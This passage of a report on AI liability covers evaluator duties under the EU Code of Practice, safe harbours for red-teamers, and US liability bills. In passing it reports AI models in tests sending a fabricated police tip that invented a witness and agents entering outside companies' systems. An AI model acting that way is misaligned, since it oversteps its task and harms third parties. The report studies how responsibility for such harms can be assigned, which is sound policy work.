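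### External evaluators in the EU Code of Practice

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code that companies can use to show they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Under its safety chapter, companies should have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models with systemic risk, in addition to testing by their own staff. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed. They can also go ahead without one if an early search finds no suitable evaluator, but must then allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

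Under the Code, companies should give evaluators enough access, information and time, with 20 business days given as an example for most tests. After release, enough evaluators should have free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. A company must not train its models on evaluators' tests without the evaluators' permission.

These commitments bind only the companies. The Code gives an injured person no claim against an evaluator who missed a fault, and the evaluator no power to stop a release. It also contains little about people outside a test whom it might harm, although it calls for access to the kind of unprotected model that caused the damage in the partner's tests.

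### Legal protection for good-faith testers

Many evaluators have no contract with the company whose model they examine. They open an ordinary account and try to make the model misbehave, which the terms of use may forbid. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues argued that the fear of lawsuits and account bans discourages this research. ("Red teaming" means attacking a system in order to find its faults.)

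Under one proposal, companies would make two promises to people who test their models. A legal safe harbour would be a commitment not to sue people who test in good faith and follow the company's rules for disclosing faults. A technical safe harbour would protect testers' accounts from suspension. Companies might favour friendly researchers, so universities or other independent bodies could decide who qualifies, or companies could offer a transparent appeals process.

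One objection to the proposal is that someone caught extracting weapon instructions could claim to be a researcher. The proposal handles this fairly well in lawsuits, because a court can examine afterwards whether the person followed the disclosure rules. It handles account suspensions less well, because a company that has to wait for an outside body before suspending a suspicious user may leave a dangerous one active.

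Another weakness is that a company can waive only its own claims. Its promise does not stop a prosecutor from bringing charges, or a stranger from suing because the tester's agent entered their computer. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but this is a policy rather than a law, and it covers only one kind of testing. It is right that the promise does not bind strangers, because a tester has no good claim to protection from the people she injures, although she does need it from a company that dislikes her findings.

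Companies that sign the Code of Practice promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators they give access to a model after its release, provided the evaluators meet conditions such as not deliberately endangering the public. The companies may normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by no more than 30 business days. But each company chooses its own evaluators, so the promise may not protect researchers it turned down.

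*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) also proposes sending reports of faults to every company they affect, since many models share the same weaknesses. Under such a system, the bank could have learned about the invented refund rules without relying on the maker to pass on the warning.

### What an evaluator can fairly answer for

Suppose an evaluator charges a developer 40,000 euros for a two-week test. She misses a fault, and the developer releases the model to ten million people. If the fault costs one in 100,000 of them 4,000 euros, the total loss is 400,000 euros, ten times her fee. If she had to pay all of it, she would have to charge far more or stop testing, and the public would lose a source of warnings. The developer earns money from all ten million users and can spread the cost among them.

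An evaluator who depends on one developer for her income has a reason to understate a serious fault. TÜV, too, was paid by the manufacturer it assessed. The evaluator should disclose who paid her, and if she made her report vague to win the next contract, she has less excuse for it.

A tester's access limits what she can know. If she tests only the bare model, she cannot vouch for the instructions and filters a bank adds to it. If the developer replaces the model a month later, her results describe the old version. She can be held responsible for using sound methods on what she received and for stating clearly what she could not examine. A developer that gives her two days and then advertises her approval should be held responsible for the impression it creates.

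Restrictions on publication shift responsibility in the same way. If a tester's contract allows her to tell only the maker about the invented refund rules, the maker becomes responsible for warning the bank. If she is free to publish and the maker does nothing, she has less excuse for staying silent. No contract should stop her from reporting a serious danger to a public authority.

Confidentiality can conflict with safety during a test. Evaluators may want to hide their questions from the developer so that it cannot prepare the model for them. But then the developer cannot watch the run and stop a model that has reached a real website, so the evaluators have to do the monitoring themselves.

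Outside checks on the developer's own tests would help too. Bot Mutiny reports that Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight organisation Transluce welcomed Anthropic's disclosure but said it "underscores the need for independent, credible, third-party verification". Some bills would reward companies for accepting such verification.

### Prevention, knowledge and redress in the testing cases

Anthropic could have prevented the false tip by adding a few words to its instructions. Either organisation could have checked the connection in the partner's tests. The UK institute could have kept its test offline. An evaluator who merely misses a fault has much less power to prevent the harm.

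Anthropic did not learn of the tip until September, but it could have known in July, because its model had written and sent the tip during Anthropic's test. Either Anthropic or the partner could have discovered the open connection.

Philadelphia can hold a named company to account only because Anthropic came forward. The tip form's contact fields were empty, and nothing in the tip identified its source. The police have not said publicly which homicide the tip concerned, so the victim's family doesn't know that a model invented a witness unless the police have told them privately. Other organisations affected by tests may have to go to court. ABC News reports that a lawsuit against OpenAI followed claims that its agents had entered the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test.

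Examining the test records promptly would have shortened the delay in Philadelphia most, but nobody had a clear duty to do it. The White House has since said AI companies must report and remedy such incidents, but Aydogan notes that its statement specified no penalties. A duty to report also has no effect until someone finds the incident. When an evaluator finds a fault before release, no rule requires her or the developer of an ordinary chat assistant's model to warn every company that builds on that model.

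## Laws and proposals that divide responsibility differently

Nobody had to warn Ines's bank about the invented refund rules, and the EU's product liability rules would not repay her money. American lawmakers have tried other ways of dividing responsibility. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) is a bill that would put most of the cost on developers. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) describes a state bill, A5607, that would put the cost on everyone who provides a chatbot. California and Colorado have passed narrower laws.

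| Rule | Who has the burden | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developer: whoever "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an AI system. Deployer: whoever "uses or operates" one | Senate bill, introduced in September 2025 |
| New Jersey A5607 | Chatbot providers, including businesses that distribute a chatbot or make it available | In an Assembly committee in mid-November 2026 |
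| California SB 243 | Operators, meaning those who make a companion chatbot platform available to users in the state | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| California AB 316 | Any defendant who developed, modified or used the AI | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Colorado's 2024 AI act | Developers and deployers of high-risk systems | Replaced in May 2026, before it took effect |

### Developers first, with deployers in reserve

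Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act. In late August 2026, PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed the bill as "introduced". It will lapse in January 2027 if Congress has not passed it.

An injured person could make a developer pay by proving any one of these:

- The developer designed the system carelessly.
- The developer failed to give adequate instructions or warnings.
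- The system did not live up to an express promise.
- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous in foreseeable use or misuse.

Liability for a dangerous defect is strict, so it applies even if the developer took "all possible care". But the bill does not define "defective condition". Someone who alleges careless design must normally show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. If courts required the same proof under strict liability, the two claims would differ little, because a developer that did not use a safer, reasonable design has usually been careless.

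Harm would include lost money and damage to reputation, and anyone could sue, whether or not they used the system. Contracts and terms of service could not waive these rights.

A deployer would pay if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. It would also pay if the developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, though it could then try to recover the money from the developer. If a solvent developer was in court and the deployer had neither modified nor misused the system, the judge would have to dismiss the deployer from the case on request.

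UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* presents these rules as an attempt to solve the difficult problem of dividing liability along the chain, but the definitions leave much of it unsolved. The bill does not separate a model from the system built on it, so Ines's bank, which designed and coded its chatbot, could itself be a developer. Read literally, the bill also makes Ines a deployer, because she uses the chatbot for personal purposes. "Design" includes testing and auditing, so a court might have to decide whether an outside evaluator is a developer.

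### Strict liability for every provider

Three members of New Jersey's Assembly introduced bill A5607 on 5 October 2026, and a committee advanced it two weeks later. The bill would require a provider to ensure that its chatbot does not injure a user. The provider would be liable even if it had taken all reasonable care or had not supplied the chatbot to that user directly. Giella notes that the bill covers customer service and productivity chatbots as well as companion chatbots.

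The bill follows a template from three advocacy groups. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) defines a provider as anyone "creating, distributing, or otherwise making available a chatbot". That includes the bank. It probably includes the hobbyist too, because the definition has no exception for people who work for free, and it might even include a teenager who writes a character for others to talk to. It is less clear whether the maker of the bank's model is a provider. The template treats a model as something underlying a chatbot, but a model that can hold a conversation may itself be a chatbot.

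Under the model text, a provider is liable for "any injury it caused a user", and the user doesn't have to prove a defect. Read literally, this makes the provider liable even when an assistant sensibly recommends exercise and the user pulls a muscle. A court could avoid that result by reading "caused" narrowly, but requiring a defect, as the AI LEAD Act does, would be more direct. Another bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Provider Liability Act*, has nearly the same definition and duty.

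A second New Jersey bill, A5090, is milder. It would make generative AI platforms pay $20,000 each time they failed to prevent specified harmful conduct, including offences involving children, but a company that had made reasonable efforts would have a defence.

### State laws on operators and autonomous AI

California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which give humanlike answers and can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be children that they are talking to AI and should take a break. A person injured by a breach can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

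The law excludes chatbots that a business uses only for customer service, so Ines's bank would have no duties under it. Other cases are less clear. Before the governor signed the bill, Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* described a hypothetical hotel chatbot concierge that remembers returning guests and keeps them talking, and warned that it could become a serious legal liability. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies are trying to shape state rules to exempt some of their key products.

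AB 316 stops a defendant from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It would rule out Air Canada's apparent suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The person suing must still prove the rest of the case, and the defendant can still blame someone else, so the law doesn't settle whether the developer, deployer or user is responsible.

Colorado's 2024 act required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI used in important decisions, such as hiring and lending. Developers also had to give deployers information about a system's known risks, which Ines's bank lacked. The legislature postponed the act, then replaced it with a narrower law on automated decisions that is due to take effect in January 2027.

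A bill in the New York State Senate fits the bank's situation better than any of these. It would require a business that uses a chatbot to answer people on its behalf to keep the answers consistent with its own policies. The business could not disclaim liability for a misleading answer that cost a user money, but it would not be liable if it corrected the information and remedied the harm within 30 days of hearing about it.

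### Federal bills on agents, and shields for developers

After AI companies disclosed that their models had hacked outside systems, Hawley announced a bill to make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Recklessness usually means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, so it is harder to prove than carelessness. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy have since introduced legislation on hacking by agents that would create civil and criminal liability for developers and operators.

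Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

Other proposals would protect developers. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress bar states from penalising AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. A broad ban could end Florida's case against OpenAI over the university shooting, while a narrow one might block only fines and leave families free to sue. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in 2025, would shield developers when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their tools, provided the developers publish certain information about the model and have not been reckless.

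*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies and override state AI laws. Injured people might lose claims under state law and gain nothing in return if only the government could enforce that duty. An earlier executive order directs the Attorney General to challenge some state AI laws, but according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the order does not address liability for harm.

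An early version of California's SB 813, from 2025, would have given a developer a defence against injury claims if a state-approved private body had certified its model. The defence would have given companies a reason to accept independent checks and courts a standard to apply. But a company that pays for its own certificate may look for the most lenient certifier, and someone injured by a fault that no certifier tested for could lose their claim.

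### Ines's loss under three bills

Suppose Ines and Marta lost $4,000 in the United States after each of three bills had become law. Assume also that the model's maker is solvent and that the court accepts that the chatbot's answer helped cause the loss, despite the fraudster's crime.

| | AI LEAD Act | New Jersey A5607 | New York bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays Ines | The maker, and the bank if it counts as the chatbot's developer | The bank, and perhaps the maker | The bank, unless it repays her within 30 days of notice |
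| What she must prove | Careless design, a dangerous defect or another listed failing | That the chatbot injured her, and that lost money is an injury | That a misleading answer cost her money |
| Marta's half | Recoverable from the same companies | Doubtful, because the duty protects users | Doubtful, for the same reason |

The New York bill would probably get Ines her money fastest, since she would need little more than a copy of the conversation and the bank's real transfer rules. Under the AI LEAD Act, she would have to prove a fault in the model. The evaluator's report would help by showing that the maker knew about the invented rules, but she might still struggle to find a lawyer for a technical dispute over $4,000, even though the Act lets claimants recover reasonable legal fees.

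The AI LEAD Act gives the developer more reason to fix the model than a rule that makes only the bank pay. Under that rule, the developer bears the cost only if the bank can recover the money from it.

### What 272 experts thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries on who is responsible for addressing 24 kinds of AI risk. The survey ran in three rounds from September to November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in each round and see each other's anonymous ratings and reasons between rounds.

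Experts gave each party a single responsibility score from 1, "not at all responsible", to 5, "primarily responsible". The score combined how far the party should lead efforts to address a risk (obligation), whether it has the skills and resources to do so (capability), and how much it contributes to the harm (causal influence).

| Party | In Ines's case | Typical rating |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI developers | Maker | 4–5 for nearly all risks |
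| Governments, regulators and standards bodies | Financial regulator | 4–5 for most risks |
| Deployers | Bank | Moderate to high for many risks |
| Users | Ines | Moderate at most |
| Affected people | Marta | 2–3 for most risks |

The ratings for users are a little uncertain, because Saeri and colleagues group users with deployers at "moderate to high" in their discussion. The order was nearly reversed for vulnerability, with users and affected people scoring 4–5 for almost every risk. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* quotes an expert who thought affected people lack the power to reduce the risks, so making them responsible would misplace accountability.

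Experts agreed most about who was primarily responsible and least about who was moderately responsible. Saeri and colleagues think this disagreement is largely about values, so more data would not settle it. For example, whether a cloud company should be held responsible for risks from many interacting AI agents depends on how much weight one gives to remote causes.

The study's main weakness for questions of law is that it used a single score. One expert may have given deployers a 4 because they could act, and another because they ought to, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate these judgments. The participants were also specialists in AI risk, some of whom had put themselves forward, and they rated broad categories such as cyberattacks and false information. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed its design, but did not influence the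 results.

### Why the party that should act need not pay

The experts rated governments about as highly as developers, but few people would conclude that taxpayers should repay Ines. A regulator can have the duty and power to act without being a good source of compensation, while an insurer can pay for the loss but cannot repair the model.

Deciding who should pay also concerns a single loss. A maker may be the party best able to reduce false answers in general but have had little to do with a particular one, for instance if the bank typed the wrong transfer rules into its instructions. A law may also sensibly make one party pay in order to influence another. If the bank has to compensate its customers and can recover the money from the maker, Ines has a defendant she can find and the maker still has a reason to improve its model. Saeri and colleagues accept that their data cannot show how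 best to hold each party accountable.

### Strict liability or fault

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged the Senate to make AI developers strictly liable, according to Roll Call. Winters and colleagues compare a harmful chatbot to a charger that starts a fire. The owner of the charger does not have to explain which engineer made a mistake. This argument is strong for AI because the developer holds the evidence about training, and even the developer may be unable to explain a particular answer.

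Strict liability also affects how much of a risky activity companies undertake, as the economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980. Suppose a new feature would earn its developer $1 million and cause $1.5 million of harm even if the developer took every reasonable precaution. The developer would launch the feature under a fault rule, because it would owe nothing for the harm. Under strict liability, it would lose $500,000 by launching, so it would keep the feature off the market.

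That result is good only if the feature's total benefit is less than the harm it causes. If users would have gained another $2 million from it, the total benefit would have been $3 million, and strict liability has kept a useful feature off the market. The developer could charge more to cover the claims, but that is harder when most people use the assistant for free.

NetChoice (2026), a technology industry group, told Illinois legislators that treating AI systems as products was a basic error. It argued that the state's fraud and negligence laws already cover bad actors without punishing responsible developers. Fault-based liability is fairer to a developer that did everything it reasonably could. It also spares companies from paying for every unwise use of a sound answer, although strict liability limited to defects largely does this too.

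A fault rule burdens the injured person with showing what a careful developer would have done, and a test based on industry practice, like the Hangzhou court's, excuses faults that every company shares. Ohm is more optimistic about existing law and told senators that the common law is flexible enough for courts to apply old principles to new situations. But courts need years of cases to produce clear rules this way, and many of those cases end in confidential settlements.

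### Leaving most responsibility with deployers

Deployers choose what a chatbot is for and often know things the developer cannot. Ines's bank knew its own transfer rules, and customers could easily find the bank. Ross Barnes, who runs an AI consulting firm, supports treating chatbots as products. But he told Newsweek that rules should target how companies deploy and supervise them, because the technology changes every quarter.

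Holding only deployers liable works well when a chatbot misstates facts about the company that deployed it. But when the model has a general fault, thousands of deployers have to find and repair a problem that the maker could fix once. The rule would also let the maker keep the savings from careless training, unless deployers had enough bargaining power to demand compensation.

### Small firms, open models and insurance

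Under the AI LEAD Act, a dentist who puts another company's chatbot on her website faces little risk of liability as long as that company can pay. If the company goes bankrupt, she may owe everything it would have owed. Cautious businesses would therefore prefer large, rich suppliers, and a new developer with a safer model might struggle to find customers. Under New Jersey's approach, the dentist is liable from the start. This gives her more reason to ask about safety, but she may be the party least able to judge the answer.

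Strict liability could persuade companies to stop publishing their models' weights, since they cannot control the copies or charge for the risk. That would deprive researchers and small firms of cheap models. The AI LEAD Act offers some protection, because a developer is not strictly liable for harm caused solely by a "substantial modification". But a change counts as substantial only if the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it, and anyone who publishes weights expects people to retrain them. The developer might therefore remain liable for harm caused by a copy that someone else retrained.

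Holding the maker responsible for a modified model would be reasonable if the maker knew that anyone could remove the safeguards in an afternoon, but harsh if the change took months of expert work. For free models, the EU's approach is more workable. It holds the company that builds a commercial product on the model responsible, although this does not help people harmed by hobbyists.

Insurance can protect small firms from a ruinous claim, and Saeri and colleagues mention compulsory insurance as one way to make companies bear costs that now fall on the public. But insurers rely on customers' accidents being mostly unrelated. Suppose 10,000 small firms each have a 1% chance per year of a $50,000 chatbot claim. If the claims are independent, an insurer can expect about 100 a year, costing $5 million, and very rarely more than 130. If all the firms use the same model and one fault triggers all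 their claims at once, the average cost is still $5 million a year, but the insurer faces a single $500 million loss about once a century.

An insurer would need far more capital to survive that year, so it would charge higher premiums or refuse to provide cover. Since January 2026, standard policy wording from the insurance data company Verisk has allowed American insurers to exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Insurance is therefore a better remedy for individual deployers' mistakes, such as a bank's outdated instructions, than for a fault in a model that thousands of firms share.
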